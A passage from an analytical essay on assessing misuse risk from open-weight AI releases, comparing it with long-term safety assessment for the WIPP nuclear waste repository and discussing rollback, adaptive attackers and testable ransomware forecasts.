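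This simple sum treats the risk as constant, but the argument for an open-weight release has to hold for tools and users that don't exist yet. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what these systems can do depends on how people prompt them, which tools they connect and what they build on top. They call the methods for anticipating misuse immature. A system that gives little help on its own might give much more after someone adds tools or trains it further, so tests at release are only a starting point. Attackers may also abandon an old system for a better one, and defenders may fix the weaknesses it could exploit, so its contribution to the risk could fall to almost nothing even though copies remain.

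The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends keeping rollback and shutdown possible where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. A developer could satisfy this by running a system only on its own computers until there is better evidence about misuse. Once it releases the weights, it can no longer roll back or shut down the copies.

### How far the repository comparison goes

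A developer releasing model weights, like the assessors of a sealed repository, has to make an argument about people it will never meet. At WIPP, the main danger is a future driller who doesn't know the waste is there, and for an open-weight system it is a future user with unknown tools. The release is harder to undo because nobody can retrieve every copy of the weights, whereas retrieving buried waste would be expensive but possible.

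The comparison fails because attackers behave differently from WIPP's drillers. The drillers aren't looking for the waste and won't change their plans to get around its barriers, so it makes some sense to estimate their drilling rate from past records. Attackers choose their targets and look for whatever the defenders have missed. A historical attack rate reflects the defences and tools of its time, and the system under assessment can itself change the rate.

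The timescales are also very different, because the inputs to a misuse model can be out of date within months. In one survey that Murray and colleagues use, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million in a year. The model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses an evaluation result of 6 in 10, whereas an earlier evaluation had found 3 in 10.

However, fast change makes misuse models easier to test than repository assessments. One of the ransomware models predicts a large increase in attacks per group once AI systems can complete all the tasks in one benchmark. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. Its absence would be evidence against the model, though not conclusive, because defences and the AI systems would have changed in the meantime.
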